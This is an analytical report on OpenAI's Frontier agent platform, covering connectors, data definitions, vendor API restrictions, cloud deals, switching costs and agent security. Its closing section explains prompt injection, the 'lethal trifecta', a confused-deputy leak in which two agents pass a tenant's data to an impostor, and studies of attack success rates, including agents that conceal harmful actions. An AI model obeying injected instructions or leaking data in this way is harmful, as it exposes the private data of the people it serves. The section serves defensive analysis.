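The example slightly overstates the standard's benefit, because few companies have 12 agents that all need the payroll system. If each agent uses only two systems, connecting them separately takes 24 links, only six more than the 18 adapters. The example also leaves out the work of deciding what each agent may do in each system. With 12 agents and six systems, someone has to make 72 of those decisions however the software is connected.

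Even when an agent has access to every system it needs, those systems can define the same term differently. Suppose a customer signs a one-year contract on 1 January for $120,000 and pays each quarter in advance. At the end of January, the sales software shows $120,000, the value of the signed contract. The billing software shows an invoice for $30,000. The accounting software shows $10,000, because the company has provided one month of service. If a director asks an agent how much revenue the customer has brought in, the agent could retrieve any of these figures, even with every connection working correctly.

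To prevent this, a semantic layer has to match customers' names across systems and also record that "revenue" in a board report means the accounting figure, while "new business" means the contract value. Each definition also needs a person with the authority to change it and a record of when it changed. Otherwise, last year's reports will stop matching this year's.

Translating directly between every pair of six systems takes 15 sets of rules, while translating each system into a common vocabulary takes only six. A programmer can write an adapter from the vendor's documentation, but the sales and finance departments have to agree on what revenue is before they can share a vocabulary. In the launch post, OpenAI called business context a semantic layer but didn't explain who writes the definitions or settles such disagreements.

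Software owners want to hold these definitions too. In the December agreement, Salesforce lets ChatGPT build charts from "trusted metrics" that a company keeps in Tableau, Salesforce's data analysis software, and publish the results back there. A company that has spent years defining its metrics in Tableau will reasonably want Frontier to read them from Tableau, because copying them into Frontier would mean maintaining two sets of definitions.

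### When there is no connector

An agent can also use software the way an employee does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This method, which OpenAI calls computer use, requires no MCP server or API, so it can work with old or obscure programs whose owners have never thought about agents.

Healthcare has many such programs, and OpenAI devoted a large release to it on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who recommends an MRI scan. To request the insurer's approval, someone has to find the required facts in the patient's record and type them into the insurer's website. A computer-use agent can open the record, find the facts and fill in the form on the website. OpenAI was developing such uses with the insurer Cigna Healthcare, the pharmacy company CVS Health, and Abridge and Ambience, two of the six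 Frontier Partners. It offered the agents through its API and its healthcare versions of ChatGPT.

OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on simulated work from a doctor's inbox. Pennic describes one task in which the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the family. It left the message unsent and put its notes in the chart unsigned, for a clinician to approve. Reviewers rated 99% of the agent's work clinically safe across 325 tasks, and physicians called it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments.

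These are good results for a method that many people considered clumsy, although OpenAI designed the study and ran the model at its highest reasoning setting. If the 99% refers to whole tasks, about three of the 325 were unsafe. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 such messages a week would get about ten unsafe drafts, which is a strong reason to keep the clinician's approval. OpenAI says organisations can configure approvals, restrict the agents' access and record audit logs.

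Computer use gives a company less precise control than the hotel's MCP connection does. That connection's token let the agent only read tickets and comment on them. An agent that works through a screen can do anything its account permits, unless the harness blocks certain actions. The company can limit those permissions by creating a restricted account. The agent may also fail when a vendor redesigns a page. For a task that a company runs thousands of times a day, a connector is usually better if one exists.

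Still, computer use weakens a software owner's control over access, because the owner would have to detect the agent or forbid it by contract to stop it. Refusing to build an MCP server may lead the owner's customers to use agents that click through its screens instead, which would leave the owner with less information about what those agents are doing.

### Slack's and SAP's restrictions

On 29 May 2025, Slack changed its API terms for outside programs. The new terms applied immediately to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). Companies that sold apps built on Slack's APIs could now distribute them only through Slack's marketplace. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) summarised the data restrictions as bans on bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes, and use of the data in large language models.

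Slack also limited how fast apps sold outside its marketplace could read messages, cutting them to one request a minute with at most 15 messages per request. A customer's own custom app could make at least 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 items per request (Slack, 2025). At those rates, a company's own app could read a million messages in 20 minutes, while an app sold outside the marketplace would need more than 46 days.

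The restrictions quickly affected Glean, whose software lets employees search all their company's documents and messages at once. This kind of search normally uses an index prepared in advance. According to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025), Glean and similar companies could no longer index, copy or store Slack data long term.

Slack said that the rate limit would help prevent "bulk exfiltration of data by unvetted third-party applications". That is a real danger, since a company's messages contain passwords, salaries and gossip. But Slack belongs to Salesforce, which sells agents that compete with the programs Slack restricted, so the rules also protected Salesforce's business. The generous limit for custom apps fits both motives, because an app that a company builds for itself is less likely to be collecting data for an outsider or to be a competitor's product.

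Slack relaxed its position somewhat that October, when it opened its Data Access API to customers themselves and added terms for a Real-Time Search API (Slack, 2025). Real-time search lets a program look up messages as needed without keeping a copy of everything. Frontier's business context will probably have to develop in this direction, because if OpenAI stored its own index of a customer's Slack messages, it would be doing what Slack had stopped Glean from doing. But searching Slack for each question would make OpenAI depend on Slack every time and make it hard to find patterns across years of conversation.

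SAP went further in 2026 with a rule aimed directly at agents. Its software runs accounting, purchasing and manufacturing at many of the world's largest companies. Its API policy prohibits integration with AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except by routes that SAP endorses (SAP, 2026). It also prohibits large-scale data extraction outside those routes. SAP can slow, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the policy.

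The first prohibition covers nearly everything people mean by an AI agent. An agent that processes an invoice by finding the purchase order, comparing the quantities and submitting a payment plans a sequence of API calls. A company that wants a Frontier agent to do this through SAP's APIs would first have to find out whether SAP endorses the route. An agent that clicks through SAP's screens might fall outside the clause, which is about APIs. But SAP also forbids customers to get around its API controls, so a cautious company would ask a lawyer first.

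SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, defended the policy on performance grounds. According to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*, he promised that SAP would provide APIs but said it would need to throttle them when "millions of calls" arrive. The concern is reasonable, because an agent that rechecks 20,000 orders every ten minutes makes nearly 2.9 million requests a day, while an employee might look up 50 orders. SAP also said in a presentation that such limits are standard in the software industry.

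But this reasoning supports a limit on request rates better than a rule about planning. An agent that plans its own actions and makes six requests an hour puts no strain on SAP's servers, yet the policy still requires it to use an endorsed route. SAP could reply that such an agent might do harm even with six requests, such as by paying the wrong supplier. That is a separate argument about safety, and it would apply to SAP's own agents too.

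*SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026), by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology executives, urged customers to resist the policy before enforcement began on 9 June. It argued that SAP was steering customers towards its own products, and predicted a "2027 pricing cliff" that SAP wasn't yet discussing. Slack and SAP have both restricted and metered access, but SAP's feared separate charge for outside agents has not been documented.

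SAP tried to reassure customers about the policy at a webinar on 30 June. One of its experts said the policy is "not about shutting doors", according to *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026) from ASUG, an association of SAP customers in the Americas. SAP also said it would put dialogue first in applying the policy, while building automated checks to flag API use that breaks the rules. Customers will learn more from how SAP treats the first few companies that connect a competitor's agent.

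Software owners also have reasons to allow outside access. A company that can't use its chosen agents with SAP or Slack may complain, delay an upgrade or eventually buy something else. Salesforce restricted access to Slack in 2025, then connected its sales software to ChatGPT in 2026. The two decisions are compatible because in both cases Salesforce keeps the data in its own systems and sets the terms of outside access. Frontier Research cautions that no independent audit backs the vendors' statement that Salesforce's permissions hold in the ChatGPT plugin. It adds that permissions designed for a person clicking through a fixed series of screens may not suit an agent with an open-ended instruction.

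Frontier's access to business systems depends partly on the vendors that make them. Even if OpenAI accepted every agent and supported every standard, SAP could still bar a Frontier agent from planning a purchase through SAP's APIs. OpenAI's best protection is probably its size, because a vendor would find it harder to refuse a product that more than a billion people use each week than to block a small search company.

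### Connections made by hand

OpenAI relies on people to do much of the work that customers might expect a platform's software to do. *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement for OpenAI's London office, makes the engineer responsible for a project from the first investigation through design and building to daily use. OpenAI judges these engineers by whether the customer's staff adopt the result and whether it changes their work.

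OpenAI recruited four consultancies on 23 February 2026 under multi-year agreements, and its *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) describes their roles. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group mainly help executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganise around them. Accenture and Capgemini do some of this too, and also "help wire Frontier into the systems and data enterprises actually run on". All four are setting up teams with OpenAI certification. These agreements name Frontier, unlike OpenAI's deals with Salesforce and ServiceNow.

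OpenAI expanded the work on 11 May by creating the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls. According to OpenAI (2026), the company started with more than $4 billion of investment and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Its engineers first look for where AI would help a customer most. They choose a few processes with the customer's managers, then build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

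In July the company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would bring its number of engineers into the "hundreds", as Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported. OpenAI wants to keep its internal team of these engineers fairly small and let the Deployment Company grow, according to an interview by Engineering Leadership, a newsletter for software managers.

Hundreds of engineers is still a small number for this market. If 300 of them worked in teams of three and each team finished a project every four months, they would complete 300 projects a year. The Deployment Company's investors and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so one project for each would take over six years. That explains why OpenAI needs the consultancies, which have far more staff. It also suggests that connecting Frontier to a company's systems was still slow work in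 2026 and had to be done separately for each customer. OpenAI would have had less reason to spend billions on engineers if customers could easily do it themselves.

The engineers' work makes Frontier more flexible. They can write an adapter for a 20-year-old warehouse program that no connector supports, or help the finance department agree on a definition of revenue. But their employer, the Deployment Company, exists to deploy OpenAI's models, which affects what they are likely to recommend. A customer that wanted them to connect a Claude agent would be asking them to help an OpenAI competitor. McKinsey and Capgemini are both investors in the Deployment Company and Frontier Alliance partners, so they have a financial interest when they advise customers on whether to choose Frontier.

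OpenAI's engineers also cannot remove a software owner's restrictions. For example, if an OpenAI engineer writes a Slack app inside one customer's account, the app might qualify for the high limits that Slack gives to custom apps. But if OpenAI then reused the design for fifty customers, Slack could treat it as a commercial product, because Slack's terms cover "templatized" custom apps. OpenAI would then have to put the app in Slack's marketplace and accept Slack's conditions.

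## Can a customer leave or run it elsewhere?

OpenAI's customers gained a much wider choice of clouds during 2026, but there is far less evidence that they can easily leave OpenAI. Suppose an insurer keeps its claims data on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and manages its agents with Frontier. It might want to run Frontier on AWS too, so that the same security controls cover the data and the agents. If it wanted to replace OpenAI with Anthropic a few years later, a choice of clouds wouldn't help much, because it might still have no way to move its agents' memories to a competitor.

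### The Amazon agreement and Microsoft's rights

On 27 February 2026, three weeks after Frontier's launch, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company and that AWS would be Frontier's "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider". OpenAI could still sell Frontier itself, but no other cloud company could resell it. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement to buy computing from AWS.

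Amazon's first payment was $15 billion. The other $35 billion depended on conditions that included a stock-market listing or undisclosed milestones, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* (2026). GeekWire found in regulatory filings that this commitment also lapses if the companies' collaboration agreement ends. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to keep its promises to Amazon.

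OpenAI had also promised Microsoft that only Microsoft's cloud, Azure, would host *stateless* access to OpenAI's models. In a stateless call, a program sends the model a request and gets an answer, and the model keeps nothing afterwards. If the insurer's agent asks a customer for photos of a burst pipe on Monday and they arrive on Thursday, the insurer's own software has to store Monday's conversation and send it to the model again with the photos.

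A *stateful* runtime does that work itself. It saves the conversation, the unfinished steps and the limits on what the agent may do, then resumes the case on Thursday. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that it was building one with Amazon. Bedrock is AWS's service for using AI models from several makers, and the new runtime would run inside each customer's own AWS environment.

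Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial rights were now divided by whether a program was stateful or stateless. The division was awkward because a stateful runtime still has to call a model at every step. In a joint statement with Microsoft on the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that Azure would host any stateless calls resulting from the work with Amazon, and that Frontier itself would stay on Azure.

Reports differed on how much of Frontier would run on AWS for a company that bought it there. InfoQ wrote that the models would run on Bedrock. VentureBeat, in an article it corrected on 9 March, wrote that the entire application would run on AWS. The joint statement contained no exception for sales through AWS, so a careful buyer that month would have wanted written confirmation of where Frontier would run.

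According to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*, The Information reported in March that Microsoft executives thought the planned AWS product might break the company's agreement with OpenAI, and the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had considered suing.

The companies settled the matter on 27 April with an amended agreement that, according to OpenAI (2026), lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. The products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, argued that Microsoft gave up exclusivity because it was hurting the value of its own stake in OpenAI. Many companies wanted models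 on the cloud they already used, which had helped Anthropic.

### Bedrock Managed Agents

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced limited previews of three products on AWS: its models, Codex and Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents. The Decoder noted that Managed Agents was the stateful runtime under a new name. Managed Agents combines OpenAI's models and harness with AWS's infrastructure, gives each agent an identity and logs its actions.

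Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told Stratechery that AWS and OpenAI had built the service from parts of AgentCore. Customer data would stay inside the customer's private network on AWS. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the same interview that OpenAI was offering the service "exclusively with Amazon".

That exclusivity is separate from Amazon's right to distribute Frontier, and the products differ. OpenAI described Managed Agents as a way to build and run agents on OpenAI's own models, and didn't promise that the product would manage other vendors' agents. When Stratechery asked whether Frontier was part of the plan, Altman said that large customers wanted a runtime, a management layer and a workspace for employees, and that "there is work to go off and now go build all that offering". Almost three months after Frontier's launch, he evidently didn't consider the whole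 package finished.

The models reached general availability sooner than the agent service. By early June, any AWS customer could use GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex on Bedrock at OpenAI's own prices, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock*. This use counted towards the minimum spending that many large companies have already promised AWS. InfoQ also quoted an engineering manager whose employer names its data processors in its customer contracts. For a company like that, using a model on an approved cloud saves a lot of legal work. GPT-5.5 was available only from Ohio at first, which raised the same problem for European banks as the Agents API did.

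Managed Agents was still in public preview on 1 December 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced more work with AWS.

### Where Frontier is on sale in late 2026

*OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026) describes what OpenAI was selling through other companies' clouds in November. It does not name Frontier among those products, even for AWS.

| Product | Where customers can buy it | Status |
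|---|---|---|
| Frontier | OpenAI's sales team; AWS under the February agreement | No marketplace listing in Haranas's account |
| OpenAI's models | OpenAI, Azure, AWS, Google Cloud; Oracle's marketplace in the US | Generally available on AWS; pilots with a few customers on Google Cloud |
| Bedrock Managed Agents | AWS | Public preview |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI; AWS Marketplace | In AWS Marketplace since 9 November |

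Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier probably still holds. The April agreement ended Microsoft's power to keep OpenAI's products off other clouds, but it couldn't release OpenAI from a promise to Amazon. OpenAI's later deals fit this reading. Its partnership with Google Cloud, announced on 21 October, offered models and Codex, and on Oracle's marketplace it sells access to its API, Codex and ChatGPT Work. These deals are only weak evidence, because OpenAI might simply prefer to sell Frontier through its own staff. Either way, a company probably can't buy Frontier from Google or Oracle.

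OpenAI placed Frontier on Azure in February and has been free to use other clouds since April. Buying through a marketplace doesn't necessarily change where a product runs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*, for instance, describes a simpler way to buy and pay for the same product. Even when agents run in a customer's own cloud, OpenAI's software still manages them.

AWS customers can now change their AI supplier without changing clouds. In April, Stratechery asked Garman whether Amazon would offer a similar agent service for other companies' models, and he said Amazon was focused on OpenAI for now. On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock. The insurer could therefore build its next agent on Claude and keep its data and network controls where they are. Moving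 an agent that has already worked on OpenAI's service for two years is harder.

### What a customer could take with it

The exit terms in Frontier's contracts aren't public. Under OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025, customers owned what they put into its services and the output, and OpenAI would normally delete that content within 30 days of the contract's end. Owning the content doesn't guarantee that a customer can download it in a form other software can use. OpenAI's launch post and its announcement with Amazon described how companies bring their systems and data to Frontier, but not how to take anything out.

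*Connectors* are the easiest part to replace. Another agent platform can use the same MCP servers once administrators approve its access. It is less certain that a customer could reuse links that OpenAI's engineers wrote by hand. On its product page, OpenAI says these engineers establish "repeatable patterns your team can own and extend over time". The insurer would want its contract to give it the code as well as the patterns.

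*Agent instructions and skills* are mostly text. Codex, for example, uses a skill format that Anthropic published as an open standard, in which each skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether agents assembled in Frontier's chat box can be exported in that form. An agent that the insurer's programmers wrote with the open-source Agents SDK is much easier to move, because they have the code and can connect it to another company's model, though they would have to retest it. Altman told Stratechery that he no longer sees the model and the harness as fully separable, and that when Codex does something impressive he can't always tell which of the two is responsible.

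*Evaluation sets* consist of test cases and the right answers. If the insurer's staff wrote 200 sample claims and decided how an agent should handle each one, they can keep a copy in a spreadsheet. The scores are less useful elsewhere. If an OpenAI model graded politeness out of ten, another company's grader may score the same reply differently, so the insurer can't tell whether a lower score comes from a ruder agent or a stricter grader.

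A list of *permissions* is easy to copy but hard to reuse, because a permission such as "may read claims" works only in software that can identify the agent making the request and the claims it covers. Altman said the industry hasn't settled whether an agent should log in with an employee's account or its own. Until it does, a common file format for agents' permissions is unlikely. The insurer loses less if it sets the limits in its claims software or in AWS, where they stay in force if it stops using Frontier.

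OpenAI documents some ways to export logs from its other products. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can send conversation records to outside compliance software, and developers using the Agents SDK can send its traces to other companies' monitoring tools. OpenAI promises logs in Frontier too, but hasn't published instructions for exporting them. The insurer may need them long after it leaves, for example if a customer disputes a refused claim three years later. It would also need more than a list of model calls. Marek Porycki, an adviser quoted by InfoQ, said AWS's logging service "logs the API call" but not "the decision rights", meaning who had the authority to act.

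Much of the *business context* never has to move, because the underlying records stay in the claims and accounting software. The definitions and unwritten customs that staff have added in Frontier would have to move. A plain list of them would be useful on any new platform, and a company will always have that list if it writes them in its own data warehouse before adding them to Frontier.

*Memories* are probably the hardest part to move. An agent may have noted, for example, that a repair firm always leaves tax off its estimates. Another agent can read the note if the runtime stores it as a sentence, but another company's model can't directly use it if it's stored as a string of numbers for one model to search. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which form Frontier uses, or whether customers can download the memories. With Managed Agents, the data stays in the customer's AWS environment, but another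 harness may not be able to use it. Some memories, such as a workaround for a fault that has since been fixed, aren't worth moving.

### An invented insurer changes platforms

In a made-up example, an insurer has 20 agents and 10 business systems, and a day of staff time costs $1,000. Connecting each system takes 20 days if staff write the connector from scratch, or two days if they use an existing MCP server. Setting up each agent and its permissions takes five days. Joining Frontier would then cost $120,000 with existing MCP servers and $300,000 without them.

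Over two years, the insurer's staff record 800 definitions and customs in Frontier and write 200 test cases for each agent, or 4,000 in all. If the insurer leaves and can't export anything, it has to recreate them. The definitions and customs take half an hour each, or 50 eight-hour days in total, and the test cases take 15 minutes each, or 125 days. The new agents also lack the old ones' memories, so for six months an extra 5% of the 20,000 monthly cases go to human staff. At $15 a case, that costs $90,000.

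The last column shows the same move, assuming the customer can export the definitions and test cases as usable files that only need checking, and the memories keep half their value.

| Cost | Joining | Leaving without exports | Leaving with good exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting 10 systems | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Setting up 20 agents | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Definitions and customs | None yet | $50,000 | $5,000 |
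| Test cases | None yet | $125,000 | $25,000 |
| Lost memories | None yet | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| Total | $120,000 | $385,000 | $195,000 |

Open connectors save the insurer $180,000 when it joins and would save it the same amount when it leaves. They therefore reduce lock-in, the cost that keeps a customer with a vendor it would otherwise leave. But the total cost of switching still more than triples in two years because of what the insurer has built up. If a competitor's platform saved $10,000 a month, switching would pay for itself in a year at the start, but would take more than three years to do so by the end of the two years. With good exports, that would drop to about 20 months.

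The cost of leaving can rise without OpenAI doing anything unfair. Most of the increase comes from work that made the agents better, and the insurer would face similar costs if it left ServiceNow or Microsoft. Coding agents might cut that cost considerably, since they can convert definitions between formats much faster than staff can. But they can't convert what the insurer can't download, and people would still have to decide whether the results are right.

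### OpenAI's answer to the worry about lock-in

At launch, OpenAI promised that customers could keep their existing agents and applications without having to move to a new platform.

A company that leaves its records in Salesforce and its older agents on their own servers will still have both if it cancels Frontier. The insurer in the example would have been much worse off if it had copied all its claims into OpenAI's software and shut down the original system. Companies that want to keep several vendors can also use Frontier for some agents and another management tool for the rest.

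But the promise covers only what a customer had before Frontier arrived, not the definitions, test cases and memories added afterwards, which account for the whole increase in the example. OpenAI could address most of this worry by publishing an export format for these additions. Before signing, a buyer could ask for a trial export of one working agent and try to run it somewhere else.

### Does the EU Data Act help?

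Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers in the EU a legal right to switch, wherever their provider is based. A contract can't require more than two months' notice. The provider must then help with the move, normally within 30 days, though it can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days isn't technically feasible. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

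The Act covers services that give customers on-demand network access to shared, scalable computing, including software sold as an online service. It doesn't mention platforms for AI agents, but Frontier probably qualifies. If so, BBVA, the Spanish bank that piloted Frontier's approach, would have these rights as a paying customer, but State Farm would not have them for its US business.

OpenAI could make two arguments against some of the duties. The Act exempts test versions supplied for a limited period, which might cover an early pilot. It also relaxes several rules for services whose main features the provider built for one customer and doesn't sell widely. This second argument might have had some force in February 2026, when OpenAI's spokesperson expected the engineers' work to be fairly bespoke, but it becomes weaker as OpenAI sells the same platform to more companies. Even a custom-built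 service has to let its customers export their data. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax the rules further for customised services, but only for contracts signed by 12 September 2025, before Frontier existed.

The right to export covers the customer's inputs and outputs, and data that its use of the service helps to generate. This seems to include test cases, definitions and logs. It probably includes memories too, since they come from the customer's own cases, but OpenAI could withhold parts of them that would reveal its trade secrets, as long as this didn't obstruct the switch. The Act generally requires a common, machine-readable format, but a competitor's agent may still not work well with the file.

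From 12 January 2027, providers also can't charge customers for switching, although they can still enforce an ordinary penalty for ending a fixed contract early. The ban would save the invented insurer nothing, because none of its $385,000 goes to OpenAI. If the insurer were in the EU, the right to export could save it up to $190,000.

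## Does connecting more agents and systems make them less safe?

Connecting more agents and business systems to Frontier makes it more useful, but each connection also increases the harm that one hijacked or mistaken agent could do. OpenAI's main protections are separate identities, explicit permissions and logs. These work best against an agent that tries to exceed its permissions. A hijacked agent that is already allowed to read customers' bank details and send email may be able to leak those details without exceeding its permissions.

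### What the security standards cover

On its product page in November 2026, OpenAI described Frontier as "aligned with" SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001, three more ISO standards on cloud security and privacy, and CSA STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme for online services.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions* went further, reporting that the platform "holds" such certifications. A company can align a product with a standard before anyone has audited it. OpenAI says Frontier uses the same security foundation as its other business products, and auditors may well have examined much of that foundation. A buyer should still ask for the audit report and check that it covers Frontier.

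Even then, the report would have a fairly narrow scope. For SOC 2 Type II, an independent accounting firm tests whether a vendor's security controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditors might pick 25 people who left OpenAI and check that each promptly lost access to customer data. This is useful to know about a company that holds so much customer information. But the auditors don't test whether an agent would pay a forged invoice, and an agent could email a customer list to a thief even if every control in the report worked as described.

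### Whose account the agent uses

OpenAI has published little about how agent identities work in Frontier, but it has documented them for workspace agents, the shared agents that customers build in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder chooses between two kinds of sign-in for each connected application. Everyone who runs the agent either signs in separately with an "end-user account" or shares one connection through an "agent-owned account".

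Suppose a manager at a housing association builds an agent that looks up tenants' records and connects it through her personal account. A trainee who uses the agent can then ask for any tenant's bank details. If the agent ran with his own account instead, he would see only the tenants on his estate. OpenAI warns about this and recommends using a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and giving it only the access the agent needs.

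End-user accounts have drawbacks too. When the association's finance director runs the agent, it can reach everything she can, far more than it needs to look up one tenant. End-user accounts also don't suit agents in Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that these agents generally use shared connections because Slack can't pause a task while each person logs in.

By default, these agents ask for approval before they change or send anything, although builders can turn this off for some applications. Builders can also add constraints, such as allowing email only to addresses at the company's own domain. Constraints limit what an agent can request but don't filter what the application returns, so an agent that can't search a mailbox for the word "confidential" may still receive a confidential email through a different search.

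Administrators can export detailed logs of all this, and OpenAI aims to deliver 99% of events within 30 minutes. That lets them investigate a leak the same day, but the logs may arrive too late to stop it, because an agent can send out a file in seconds.

### Two harmless agents and a leak

Now suppose the association adds a second agent to answer emails from the public. This agent can send email but can't open tenants' files, while the records agent can open the files but can't send anything outside the association. An administrator reviewing each agent separately would reasonably approve both. She then lets them work together so the email agent can find out when a repair is due.

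A stranger pretending to be a tenant's solicitor emails to ask for the tenant's payment history. The email agent passes the request to the records agent, which returns the history, and the email agent sends it to the stranger. Both agents have acted within their own permissions.

Security engineers call a program like the records agent a *confused deputy*, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The usual remedy is to send the original requester's permissions along with the request. The records agent would then refuse, since a member of the public has no right to the file. This is hard even when one company makes both agents. It is harder when they come from different vendors, because both agents have to interpret the permissions in the same way and MCP doesn't provide a common format for them.

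The number of possible pairs of agents also grows faster than the number of agents, from one pair with two agents to 190 with 20. OpenAI says Frontier's agents can work together in parallel, but it hasn't publicly explained whose permissions apply when one agent hands work to another.

### Prompt injection and the "lethal trifecta"

The stranger fooled the email agent with an ordinary lie that might have worked on a clerk too. Agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts an instruction in an email, web page or document and the agent follows it. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a model receives its user's request and the contents of the email as one sequence of text, so it can't reliably tell which instructions came from the user.

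Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a visitor types text into a website's form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. They have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data in a language model.

Prompt injection is most likely to lead to data theft when an agent can access private data, read content that an attacker could have written, and send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Many useful agents have all three abilities. An email assistant, for example, reads private messages, receives mail from strangers and sends replies. Blocking outgoing email may not be enough, because a link or an image request can also carry data out.

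MCP worries Willison because it encourages people to combine tools from different makers. He says vendors usually fix such vulnerabilities in their own products promptly, but they can't protect a customer who connects products in ways they didn't foresee. When OpenAI announced connectors for its agent-building tools in October 2025, he wrote in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* that it sounded like "a lethal trifecta problem".

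The concern applies at least as much to Frontier. Its business context layer gives agents private company data, and any agent that deals with customers or suppliers reads what outsiders write. A company mostly has to rely on restricting what those agents can send. Allowing email only within the company would have protected the housing association's tenants, but it would also have stopped the email agent from answering them.

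### What happened when researchers combined tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 1,360 MCP servers offering 12,230 tools. They tested which tools could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, the three capabilities needed to steal data. They found at least one of these capabilities in 27.2% of the servers, but all three in only two. Someone who checked each server separately would therefore have found very few that could carry out a whole theft on its own.

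The researchers then built ten combinations of popular tools, nine using tools from several servers and one using tools from a single server. They ran an attack on each combination ten times in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. The attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine combinations leaked data at least once. The combination that never leaked data joined a web reader, a work planner and a music catalogue, which have little in common.

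The results depended heavily on the model. In a further test with one combination of tools, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. The harness also mattered for some models. GPT-4.1 leaked data in nine of 15 runs in Codex but only one of 15 in Cursor.

Zhao and colleagues tested agents that could act without asking for approval, a riskier setting than OpenAI's default for workspace agents. But people often turn approval off. The researchers cite usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let an agent act without asking.

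MCP may add to the danger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three models from 2024 on 847 attack scenarios, with and without MCP. On average, attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without it and 53.7% with it. The success rate rose most for attacks that spread from one server to another, from 19.7% to 61.3%. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) gives a smaller increase of 7 to 15 percentage points. Current models would probably resist more of these attacks, so the increase is more informative than the success rates.

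In a larger experiment, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine vendors. An attack succeeded if the agent did something harmful and, in most scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's models were among the more resistant. The study's many co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

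The researchers call these rates an upper bound for a single attack, because competitors knew far more about each agent than a real attacker normally would. Even so, a rate of 0.5% means one success in 200 attempts, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. The few attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

Both models and attackers have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI agents search for successful attacks in 100 scenarios. The most resistant model they tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after the full 320. Three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, did so in only 1%. The researchers concluded that prompt injection is "quite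 far from solved".

Their test was harsh in some ways. They turned off Google's defences outside the model. In each scenario the attackers had to trigger one specific action that was unrelated to the user's task but not malicious, so a model might have had less reason to refuse it. They also didn't test models from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the gap between 66% and 1% is too large for these details to explain, and it's a problem for an open platform. A company with agents from six vendors may not know which model each one uses, and an attacker needs to fool only the weakest agent that can reach the data, directly or through another agent. A closed stack built on one highly resistant model has an advantage here.

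### What a shared manager changes

A company that doesn't buy Frontier will often have agents anyway. Volk, the Omdia analyst who hoped Frontier could "tame" agents made with OpenClaw and Claude Cowork, told TechTarget that such tools "can wreak a ton of havoc at the enterprise level". Both had featured in prominent reports of security flaws in the three weeks before Frontier's launch. If employees are already running such agents with their own passwords, registering the agents and reducing their access should make the company safer.

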